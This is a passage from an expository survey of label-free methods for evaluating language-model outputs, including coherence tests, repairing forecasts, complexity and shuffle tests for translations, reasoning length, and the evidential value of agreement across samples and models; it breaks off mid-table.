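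Andrews extends the argument from beliefs to preferences. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys two apples and four pears. When apples cost $2 and pears $1, it buys four apples and two pears. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8, so the model chose each basket over the other when it could have bought either. No stable preference for more fruit over less can explain this cycle of choices. Afriat's theorem states that a set of purchases contains no such cycles if and only if some utility function, a numerical ranking of baskets in which more is better, makes every purchase the best one affordable.

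A standard index of consistency for such choices is the largest factor, up to 1, by which one can multiply the budgets in these comparisons without producing a contradiction. It is 0.8 for the fruit example and 1 for perfectly consistent choices. According to results that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 across four kinds of budget task, but the tasks involved only two goods, which makes contradictions harder to produce. A theorem by Echenique and Saito gives a similar test for choices under uncertainty, where a single set of beliefs and a single utility function must explain every choice. Andrews knows of no one who has applied that test to a language model.

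A forecaster can be "rational" in this sense and still be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain of one well-defined outcome, for instance that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster gives probability 1 to every event that includes the outcome and 0 to every event that excludes it. Those answers come from a single distribution, so they are perfectly coherent however many events the evaluator adds. On the 14 stock events, the forecaster is certain of a return in the top range. If the return lands in any other range, eight of the 14 answers have the maximum possible error. That gives a Brier score of 8/14, or 0.57, which is worse than the 0.2157 averaged by the least accurate of the 15 real models.

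Dragonevskiy reports that in a model with 7 billion parameters, near-zero incoherence coincided with near-maximal confidence on most items, and attributes part of the apparent coherence to that confidence. This is possible because coherence guarantees only that some probability distribution fits the answers. Andrews accepts that the beliefs and preferences of a model that passes every test "could be arbitrary".

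### Why repairing incoherence need not add accuracy

Incoherent answers always contain an error, and making them coherent can improve them in one sense. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for any incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one with a better total score whatever happens. Their theorem covers the Brier score and every other continuous scoring rule under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating their real probabilities.

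An example from Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, shows what the theorem promises. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so it cannot be more likely. The nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. Adding up the squared errors on the two questions gives:

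| Result | Original forecast | Repaired forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate does not win by 1% | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| The candidate wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| The candidate wins by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The repaired forecast has a lower total squared error in every row, but an individual answer can get worse. If the candidate wins by at least 5%, the squared error on the second question rises from 0.25 to about 0.30. Yuan and colleagues make the same point with probabilities. If the true chances were 40% and 30%, the first answer was exactly right and the repair made it wrong. As with other failed checks, the conflict does not show which answer is wrong.

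The guaranteed gain can also be tiny. For the Brier score, the guaranteed reduction in total squared error is the squared distance between the original and repaired forecasts, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 here. An arbitrage profit of 0.002, like GPT-OSS-120B's, therefore guarantees an improvement of at most 0.000004 per question.

Yuan and colleagues tested several repairs on GPT-5.1 with web search, using 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones: the opposite event, a full list of alternative outcomes, and a chain of events in which each implied the next. The initial forecasts were badly incoherent. Probabilities for a full list of outcomes, which should add up to 1, typically missed by almost half. The researchers then measured how each repair changed the Brier score on the original questions, where a negative change is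 an improvement:

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums to 1 | Change in violations of ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent forecast | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to reconcile the numbers | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Use a trained model that reads the reasoning behind every forecast | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
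| Use a trained model that sees only the questions and numbers | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |

The two repairs that removed every violation either barely improved accuracy or reduced it. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the total over all the related questions, while the Brier score here covers only the original ones. A good answer to an original question can become less accurate when the repair averages it with poor answers to related questions. Paleka and colleagues had already found that repairing forecasts to fit a rule did not reliably make them more accurate.

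The most accurate repair in the table used a smaller model that Yuan and colleagues had trained on past questions with known outcomes. Its input included the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast, so it could assess which of two conflicting answers had better support. Without the reasoning, most of the gain in accuracy disappeared, though the answers remained almost as coherent.

Yuan and colleagues argue that accuracy and consistency together require all three parts of their method: the reasoning, the related questions and an explicit penalty for inconsistency. Their results give little evidence that the penalty improves accuracy. When they trained the model without it, the Brier score improved by 9.7%, which was not significantly different from the 9.3% improvement with the full method, while violations fell by much less. Replacing the related questions with ten forecasts for the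 same question improved the score by 8.9%, which was not a significant difference either.

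## Expected complexity and other structure in the answers

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes most of the coherence checks, but its answers are plainly too simple. If an evaluator knows roughly how complicated the right answers must be, answers that are much simpler or much more complicated must contain errors. Whether this check works depends on how the evaluator defines "complicated".

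### Three meanings of complexity

Complexity can refer to the amount of information in the answers. Kolmogorov complexity defines this as the length of the shortest computer program that prints them. Evaluators approximate it by compressing the answers and measuring the size of the result. A million repetitions of "yes" shrink to a few kilobytes or less, while the results of a million coin flips take up about 125 kilobytes even when compressed.

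Compression gives only an upper limit on an answer's complexity. An ordinary compressor cannot store the first million digits of π in less than about 415 kilobytes, the space that a million random digits need, yet a program of a few lines can print them. To prove that an answer has no shorter description, an evaluator would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and no general method can determine which will eventually stop and print the answer. An evaluator can therefore prove that an answer is simple, but in general cannot prove that it is complex.

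Complexity can also mean the length of the rule that links questions to answers, which can be very different from the amount of information in the answers. The parity rule takes one sentence to state, but a compressor given only its answers to random strings can compress them no better than coin flips.

To measure a rule's length, one usually fixes a family of candidate rules and counts the bits needed to pick one out. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) do this for translators in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. In one simulation, which uses sentences like "sharks eat salmon", the translator has to match nine things named in the source language with nine of the ten named in English. There are 3,628,800 ways to do this, so the rule is about 22 bits long. If each of the 81 possible sentences could instead have any of 100 translations,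 the rule would take about 538 bits. These figures are upper limits, because another family might describe the same rule more briefly.

Finally, complexity can mean the work needed to find an answer. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a question's complexity as the smallest number of steps in any valid solution, counted on a fixed idealised computer. Finding this minimum is generally intractable, so people instead measure the work a particular system does, such as the running time of a program or the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model generates while reasoning.

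Running time is easy to measure when a model writes code. Suppose a model writes a sorting program and the evaluator times it on random lists of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 items. If the time grows like nᵏ, doubling the length n multiplies the time by 2ᵏ. Times of 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds give k = 2, so the program probably compares nearly every pair of items. With a good sorting method, each doubling would multiply the time by only slightly more than two.

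Sorting also has a proven minimum number of comparisons. Ten different items can start in any of 3,628,800 orders. A program that learns about the items only by comparing two at a time and makes at most 15 comparisons can behave in at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways. Each way is right for only one starting order, so the program sorts fewer than 1% of the orders correctly. An evaluator could conclude this without looking at any output. But a program that puts the largest item first when the user wanted the smallest first can make enough comparisons and still be wrong every time. For most problems, nobody has proved a useful minimum, and a program that runs faster than expected may just use a better method.

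### From the right complexity to the right answer

The argument for trusting answers of the expected complexity has three premises:

1. The right answers have a complexity within a range that the evaluator knows.
2. The evaluator's measure tracks that complexity.
3. Unreliable answers fall outside the range.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to reject an answer outside the range. Trusting an answer inside it requires premise 3 as well. Suppose an evaluator asks for English translations of 100 different articles in Santali, a language of eastern India, and receives them from three useless models:

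| Model | Information in its translations | Rule from articles to translations |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the same English article every time | Far too little | Far too short |
| Returns random letters | Far too much | Far too long |
| Invents a new, fluent article each time | About right | Too long, but nobody can prove it |

Premise 1 holds here because 100 different articles need 100 different translations. It is less certain for short answers. If someone asks whether each of 200 bridges can carry a 20-tonne lorry, and all of them can, then answering "yes" every time is correct. To reject those answers as too simple, the evaluator would have to know that some of the bridges are too weak.

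The measure works well on the constant answer, since compressing 100 copies of one article proves that they contain little information. It is less conclusive for the random letters, because failing to compress them doesn't prove that they contain a lot. In practice, though, the evaluator would have little doubt, since random letters take about 4.7 bits each and a good compressor reduces English to between one and two bits per letter. Measuring work is less useful, because any of the three models could produce pages of irrelevant reasoning before it answers.

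The fluent inventions are a counterexample to premise 3. An article about a railway and an article about wild animals contain similar amounts of information, whichever topic the source covered. In principle, the rule for real translation is shorter, because a translator uses one vocabulary and one grammar for any number of articles, while inventions unrelated to their sources have to be listed one by one. But an evaluator who cannot read Santali does not have the short rule for comparison and cannot prove that the inventions lack one. The evaluator needs some visible sign that the translations depend on their sources.

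### Comparing translations with a shuffled copy

People who study unreadable texts often compare them with scrambled copies, so they don't need to know in advance what range of values to expect. *Probing the statistical properties of unknown texts* (2013) applied this method to the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an undeciphered script. It divided each statistic by its average over ten copies with the words shuffled, so a result close to 1 means that the statistic does not distinguish the original word order from a random one. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) used description length to compare languages developed by artificial agents with shuffled and random baselines. These comparisons can show that a text has structure, but not what it means.

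*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) uses shuffling to test translations. It is motivated by systems that translate whale calls into English, for which no reference translations exist. The evaluator splits a recording into segments, normally whenever a different animal starts calling, and has the system translate each segment without seeing the others. A judge then compares the translations in their true order with the same translations in a shuffled order, and picks the version that makes more sense.

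For k translated segments T = t₁…tₖ, the loss is the share of shuffled versions that the judge prefers:

ℓ(T) = (1/(k! − 1)) Σ ρ(T, T_π)

The sum covers every order π except the true one, and ρ is 1 if the judge prefers the shuffled version T_π and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 − ℓ, so guessing gives 0.5. Six segments have 719 wrong orders. The experiments used ten of them and showed the judge each pair twice, swapping which version came first, because some judges tend to choose the one they see first.

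A conversation can stop making sense when its order changes. For example, a young whale might ask to dive, its mother might object that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the young whale might reply that it was fifty. The exchange would not make sense if the reply came first. A language model can be used to measure this difference, because a text to which it assigns probability p can be compressed to about log₂(1/p) bits. Goldwasser and colleagues gave GPT-3 a sentence about seeing turtles at the reef. They report that the sentence took about 13 bits when the speaker had just mentioned coming back from the reef, and about 27 when the speaker had come from an ocean basin.

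Translating the segments separately is essential because a system given the whole recording could invent a coherent story and get a perfect score. If the translations contain no information about where their segments came in the recording, every order of a given set of translations is equally likely to be the true one. The judge will then prefer the true order to a shuffled one half the time on average, regardless of which translations or orders it favors. A score reliably above 0.5 therefore shows that the translations carry some information about the order of the segments.

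Paradise and colleagues give the example of a Santali Wikipedia article about a railway line in the Indian city of Patna. Translating the whole article at once, GPT-3.5 produced an essay about wild animals, and GPT-4 produced one about the Sarna religion. Both are fluent, and a reader who doesn't know Santali could not easily tell that they are invented. Given one paragraph at a time, GPT-3.5 wrote passages about forest fires, a rebellion, injustice, traditional government, a thirsty crow and a tiger, in no obvious order. GPT-5's six paragraphs were all about the railway.

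Asking a model to rate a translation's quality does not expose such inventions. When Paradise and colleagues had a model rate whole-article translations without a reference, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-5. More than 94% of each model's translations scored at least 90 out of 100. Many of GPT-4o-mini's highly rated translations scored close to zero once the judge could compare them with the English article.

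### Why a complex language helps

The shuffle test does not work on a simple signalling system. If cows mostly call "I'm here. Where are you?", a perfect translation makes as much sense in any order, so it scores 0.5. Goldwasser and colleagues had already analysed how a language's complexity affects whether anyone can translate it without examples. Their method chooses the translator from a family of translators whose outputs are most plausible as English.

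In their animal-sentence model, n is the number of things English has names for and r the number named in the source language. The average number of facts about each thing is d, α measures how well the two languages agree on the facts, and m is the number of source sentences. With 99% probability, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most of the order of

log n/(α²d) + (1/α)√(r log n/m)

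More recordings shrink only the second term. The first term shrinks when each thing takes part in more facts, because the pattern of facts then identifies it. For instance, "bwytaodd siarc siarc" is the only Welsh sentence in their illustration that repeats a word, and "sharks eat sharks" is the only English one that does, so "siarc" probably means shark. If every animal ate every other, the sentences would not show which word meant which animal.

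Their other model assumes no grammar, only that some English sentences are nonsense, such as a claim to have died three times tomorrow. A wrong translator will sometimes produce such a sentence. Suppose a tenth of all sentences are nonsense, and a translator gets 200 of 1,000 texts wrong. If each mistake has an independent one-in-ten chance of being nonsense, the translator produces no nonsense with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about seven in ten billion. Even with a million such translators, the chance that any of them produces no nonsense is below 0.1%. The general bound is on the order of ln|Θ|/(α min(m, |T|)), where |Θ| is the number of translators in the family, α is now the share of nonsense, and |T| is the number of different texts in the source language.

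This is the most favourable case for the expected-complexity argument, because the translator's description is short compared with the language it has to explain. But both results assume that the family contains the correct translator, and that it is random which facts hold or which sentences are nonsense. Real mistakes can be systematic. For example, a translator that swaps "left" and "right" throughout may never produce an absurd sentence.

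Paradise and colleagues also prove that if someone picks from a family F the translator with the lowest loss on m recordings, then with probability 1 − δ its true loss exceeds the best in the family by at most √(2 ln(|F|/δ)/m). For translators that take a million bits to specify, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 with 99% confidence would require about 139 million recordings. They also compare listening to animals with experiments that play sounds to them, which can disturb the animals. If an observation costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, then listening comes within about 0.05 of the loss that experiments achieve, for a quarter of the budget, even when every experiment reveals one full bit of the best translator's specification. Both results hold for any loss between 0 and 1, so they do not show that a low shuffle loss means a correct translation.

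### Tests on scarce and invented languages

Paradise and colleagues needed languages for which translations exist to test whether the score tracks accuracy. They chose ten Wikipedia articles in each of ten languages with little online text, including Santali, Tulu, Yakut and Lao, and used the first six paragraphs of each article. All the articles dated from after 1 June 2024 and had an English counterpart. Fifteen OpenAI models translated them, which gave 1,500 pairs of article and translator. A language model also rated each translation against the English article.

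The test requires a capable model as the judge. On English articles that needed no translation, GPT-3.5 distinguished the true order from a shuffled one 61% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 96% of the time. GPT-4.1 nano chose the option in the same position in 99.9% of comparisons, so the researchers left it out.

They repeated the study with ten languages invented by GPT-5 for imaginary aliens, such as a species that converses in neutrinos. The translators received a long description of each language, and the segments were single sentences. The table shows how the shuffle score correlated with the rating against the reference:

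| Averaged over | Scarce languages | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Each translator's texts | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Each language's texts | 0.86 | 0.94 |

These are strong results for ranking translators. For individual translations of the Wikipedia articles, the correlation was only 0.54, so the shuffle score accounts for about 29% of the variation in the reference rating. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because the English articles are not direct translations and ten shuffles give only a rough estimate of the score. The invented languages are also not a fully independent test, because GPT-5 wrote both the texts and the reference translations and was one of the translators.

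The threshold of 0.5 is a weak standard, because even the poor translators scored far above chance. On the scarce languages, the translators' average shuffle scores ranged from roughly 0.8 to 0.95, while their average ratings against the reference ranged from about 30 to 70 out of 100. Encyclopedia articles probably make high shuffle scores easy to reach, because they open by introducing their subject and often continue in chronological order.

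Paradise and colleagues acknowledge that a bad translator could score perfectly. If every segment began with a number, a system that translated only the numbers would reveal the whole order, though they point out that anyone reading the output would notice. A consistent substitution, such as turning every "mother" into "rival", would be harder to spot, and the translated conversation might still read best in its true order.

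The test can also miss errors within a segment. In one of GPT-5's translations of the Santali article, the railway minister renews the line in 1962–63. In the other, he has two new roads built because of a movement on the border. The two conflict, so at least one is wrong, but either fits at that point in the article.

Some biologists doubt that animal communication is rich enough for such methods. *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* warns that the context of animal signals is very difficult to determine. According to the Ynetnews article *Talking to animals as people fantasize*, it also argues that researchers need controlled experiments on how animals respond, and that animals communicate about a narrow range of matters. If that is right, a good translator may score near 0.5, so a low score would not count against it.

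For human languages, evaluators can also translate a text back and forth repeatedly and order the versions by number of rounds, which requires no human labels. In *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone*, Saba and Skiena (2025) train an evaluation system on such versions and test whether it can pick which of two is fewer rounds from the original. However, the method needs a system that can already translate in both directions.

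### Does reasoning get longer when problems get harder?

Evaluators can also look at how much reasoning a model produces before it answers. Zhang and colleagues propose that an ideal model's reasoning length C should be proportional to the question's complexity κ, and that its accuracy A should fall exponentially:

C(x) ≈ ακ(x) and A(x) = e^(−λκ(x))

The accuracy formula follows if each step succeeds independently with the same probability and any single mistake makes the answer wrong. Since nobody can compute κ in general, the paper tests two consequences. Reasoning should get longer as questions get harder, and the reasoning for two unrelated questions asked together should be as long as the reasoning for each one asked separately, added together.

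The first test used 40 questions with 30 versions each, where version N repeats an operation, such as updating a small table of numbers, N times. Reasoning length rose with N in all 11 models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.967 to 0.995 for ten models and 0.875 for the weakest, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On the language questions, that model's reasoning tended to get shorter as N rose.

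Accuracy fell over the same range, with correlations between −0.868 and −0.981, so the models passed the length test while making more mistakes as difficulty rose. Longer reasoning on a harder question shows at most that the model responds to difficulty. The correlations also use averages over 40 questions, so they are little help in judging whether the length of any one answer is suspicious.

All the models failed the addition test. On 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics problems, the reasoning length for the combined question typically differed by a third to a half from the sum of the lengths for the two separate problems. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 used 1,197 tokens to square a sum and 817 to compute the sum and then square it, and it was right more often on the two-step task. Failing the test does not prove that an answer is wrong, because a correct answer can come with reasoning of any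 length.

### The puzzle dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. As the puzzles grew, the models reasoned for longer at first, but their reasoning became shorter near the size at which accuracy fell to zero, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

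A drop in reasoning length could be a useful warning for an evaluator without labels, but only if the harder problem required more reasoning, and critics questioned whether it did. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. The crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. A model that identified this and stopped early would have been right, but the study would have counted its answer as a failure.

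Lawsen also argued that long answers run into output limits. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for only 12 or 13 disks, and some answers included a note that the list was being cut short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though the trials were few. The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because a Tower of Hanoi solution is long but each move follows from a simple rule.

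In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks. They replied that output limits could not explain the collapse, which began at seven or eight disks. Eight disks need 255 moves, but the first mistake typically came around the 40th. Models also failed river crossings with three pairs, which take only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found support for both sides. When they removed the pressure on output length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, it still struggled from about eight disks. On solvable river crossings, it handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat without using many tokens. It used the most tokens, and failed most often, with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.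 The number of pairs was therefore a poor predictor of both reasoning length and difficulty.

### Reasoning length in current models

Later models have well exceeded the 2025 limits on some of these puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on stacking blocks. The model produced the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while a standard planning program struggled beyond about 25. The length of its reasoning grew roughly in line with the complexity of the plan.

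These problems have an exact expected complexity. When every goal block starts in a different tower and the lowest one is already in place, the shortest plan has

2 × (number of blocks on top of the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

moves. With three goal blocks and five blocks in the way, that makes 14. A plan of 12 moves must be wrong, and an evaluator can say so without following it. A plan of 14 moves may still be wrong, and a longer one may be valid. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, Gemini's valid plans were about 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

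More reasoning does not reliably improve answers either. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on questions about long records of computer sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose steadily from 79.2% without reasoning to 86.2% with the most reasoning. On questions where the right answer was that the record does not settle the matter, GPT-5.5 did best at its high reasoning setting, with 84.3%, but its low, medium and extra-high settings all did worse than no reasoning.

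Comparing reasoning length between models is even less informative. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 125 kinds of spatial puzzle that people solve by clicking and dragging on a screen. Success rates were 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 32.0% for Kimi K3 and below 5% for several smaller models. The stronger models did not reason for longer than the weaker ones, but they did spend a larger share of their reasoning on the hard puzzles. In the open-weight models, reasoning rarely corrected an early mistake about what was on the screen. Instead, it added made-up evidence for the mistake, which an evaluator looking only at length would have counted as effort.

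## How much a passed check should raise trust

Even when a pass does not prove an answer right, it is evidence for the answer if right answers pass more often than wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass measures how strong that evidence is:

L = P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by L, the pass rate of right answers divided by the pass rate of wrong ones. If 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones pass, L is 3, and a pass raises a 50% chance of being right to 75%. If wrong answers pass as often as right ones, L is 1, and a pass should not change the odds, however strict the check looks. Measuring L requires knowing which answers are wrong, so the figures in this section come from questions with known answers.

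### Agreement among repeated samples

The most common check of this kind looks for agreement among several answers from one model. It began as a way to improve answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) had a model reason through a problem several times and kept the most common final answer, on the idea that different lines of sound reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different ones. People then began treating a large majority as a sign that the answer was right. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) used agreement to detect invented statements without an outside source, and tested this on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people.

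Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared the meanings of answers instead of their wordings. Their method samples ten answers, groups those that imply each other, and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. If all ten answers mean that fado is the national music of Portugal, the entropy is zero, even if their wordings differ. If six give one protein and four give another, it is 0.97 bits. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time (an AUROC of 0.79), compared with 69% for entropy computed from wordings and 50% for guessing. The method is meant to detect only errors that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

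*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined how well agreement among a model's answers predicts correctness on hard questions. In the main study, 53 people drew 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1 models. Agreement correlated with correctness in all 12 comparisons, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so strong agreement was barely informative about correctness.

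### Four counts from financial questions

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, provide the counts needed to work out both likelihood ratios. They took 200 questions from each of four sets. Three sets contain multiple-choice questions from professional exams, and the fourth, FinQA, asks for calculations from financial tables. A model wrote three variants of each question for up to ten kinds of change:

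- reordering the options, relabelling them, or rewording the wrong ones
- paraphrasing or translating the question
- adding true context or irrelevant text
- swapping symmetric conditions
- negating the question, which changes the right answer
- asking for the reasoning in different ways

GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the original questions and the variants. A set of answers passed if it scored at least 0.8 on a scale of agreement from 0 to 1. The table shows whether the original answer was right:

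| | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Failed | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

The check passed 92.5% of the right answers and 60.2% of the wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.925/0.602, or about 1.5. A pass therefore raises the odds that an answer is right from 10.5 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Failures were much more informative, because 39.8% of wrong answers failed compared with 7.5% of right ones, a ratio of about 5.3 in favour of an error. Even so, two-thirds of the original answers that failed were right, and the model had given a different answer to a variant.

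An evaluator who kept only the answers that passed would cut the error rate by a third but still keep 60% of the errors. How much a pass should raise trust also depends on the prior odds that an answer is right. If the model got half the questions right and the check had the same likelihood ratio, a pass would raise the chance of a right answer only from 50% to about 61%.

These percentages are less certain than they would be if the 23,170 observations were independent. The study reused at most 800 questions across kinds of change and six combinations of models, so one persistent error can be counted dozens of times.

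### Errors that survive every variant

Many errors pass a consistency check because the check detects only variation, and the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples or variants. These are consistent errors. For example, a model that has learned the wrong formula for a bond's price will probably apply it whatever the order of the options.

Zhang and colleagues report that 77.7% of the consistent errors (942 of 1,213) were identical across all variants. This figure probably reflects the question format, because the three multiple-choice sets contributed exactly 942 consistent errors and FinQA the other 271. It seems that every consistent error on the multiple-choice sets was identical and none on FinQA counted as identical, perhaps because calculated answers can agree without matching exactly.

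The scoring rule explains the multiple-choice result. If four answers don't all match, the highest they can score is 0.59, for a three-to-one split, so a score of 0.8 requires all four to match. For multiple-choice questions, every threshold from 0.6 to 1 is therefore the same test, which weakens one of the study's arguments. Zhang and colleagues infer that consistent but wrong answers are not borderline cases because their share of observations fell only from 7.2% to 5.05% as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 1.

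Identical errors limit what repetition can achieve. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of ten passes, each worth 1.54, would give about 73, but this assumes that each pass is independent evidence. A consistent error can pass all ten. If a share c of wrong answers passes however many times the evaluator repeats the test, then

L ≤ 1/c

because right answers cannot pass more than 100% of the time. With c at 60%, the ratio cannot exceed 1.7.

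Shuffling the answer options can still expose some of these errors. When Ding did this for 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of them. Some of the agreement among samples therefore came from a bias toward certain positions, which resampling in a fixed order would not reveal.

Consistent errors also make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as consistent only if all 15 random samples meant the same as the model's standard answer. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but for consistent errors the AUROC was only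 0.36 to 0.54. The low scores nearly follow from the definition, since answers that all mean the same thing have almost no entropy, whether they are right or wrong.

### What a second model adds

A second model should help if it makes different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues give an exact formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

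Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model errs on 10% of false claims and the other on 5%, both err on 0.5% of them when their errors are independent and on about 2.5% when the correlation is 0.3. The maximum is 5%, when the first model also makes every error the second makes.

The financial study gives a sense of the size of this effect. Both models answered 4,264 of the same combinations of question and change. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 45, but both were wrong on 282, including 159 on which both were also consistent. Zhang and colleagues compare the 159 with the 45, but the 45 appears to be the expected number of shared errors of any kind. The models' overall rates of consistent error, 5.2% and 5.4%, imply only about 12 shared consistent errors if the errors were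 independent, so the excess is larger than the comparison suggests.

If the two models had similar error rates, the expected count of 45 implies that each erred on roughly 10% of these items. When one was wrong, the other was then wrong about 64% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that combining models does not detect consistent errors. This is a little too strong, because each model probably made around 225 consistent errors on the shared items and the two had 159 in common, so each made dozens that the other did not.

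Models often choose the same wrong answer as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even if they came from different companies. A third is a low baseline, because models also favour certain answer letters. Ding accounted for this preference and still found more agreement than expected, though in a small sample. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 GPQA questions and chose the same option on ten, compared with about five predicted from their letter preferences.

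Majority voting does little to correct errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong answer.

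*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that if all the models are wrong on a share β of the questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of them. In its tests, β was close to zero on multiple-choice GPQA questions but above zero when models had to write their own answers to the same questions. Lucky guesses probably explain part of this difference, since with many models, at least one is likely to pick the right option by chance.

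Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine models from seven families add to one another. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another for 1,000 pairs, with the majority verdict of 100 people as the label. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

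With φ at 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time (odds of 10 to 1), compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges (about 10,000 to 1).

Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the panel's overall shortfall to shared difficulty. But the study measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and some pairs may be easy for people but hard for models. On disputed pairs, a verdict that differs from the majority's may be reasonable.

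Choosing models from different families helps only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, the average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%), and with another way of reading the activations it was slightly higher.

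Tan and colleagues provide the best evidence for using a second model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made consistent errors. The criterion was strict, and the questions were not multiple-choice, which leaves more room for different mistakes.

### Repeated runs on hard questions

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, studied agents that search for documents, read them and then answer. Four models attempted 200 questions ten times each. A model's accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where its ten attempts used at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% where they used four or more.

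Difficulty could explain this gap, since a hard question makes an agent both more likely to try different things and more likely to be wrong. Mehta therefore grouped the questions by the four models' average accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on its consistent questions:

| Questions | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
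| All 200 | 17.6 | 32.8 | 26.1 | 45.3 |
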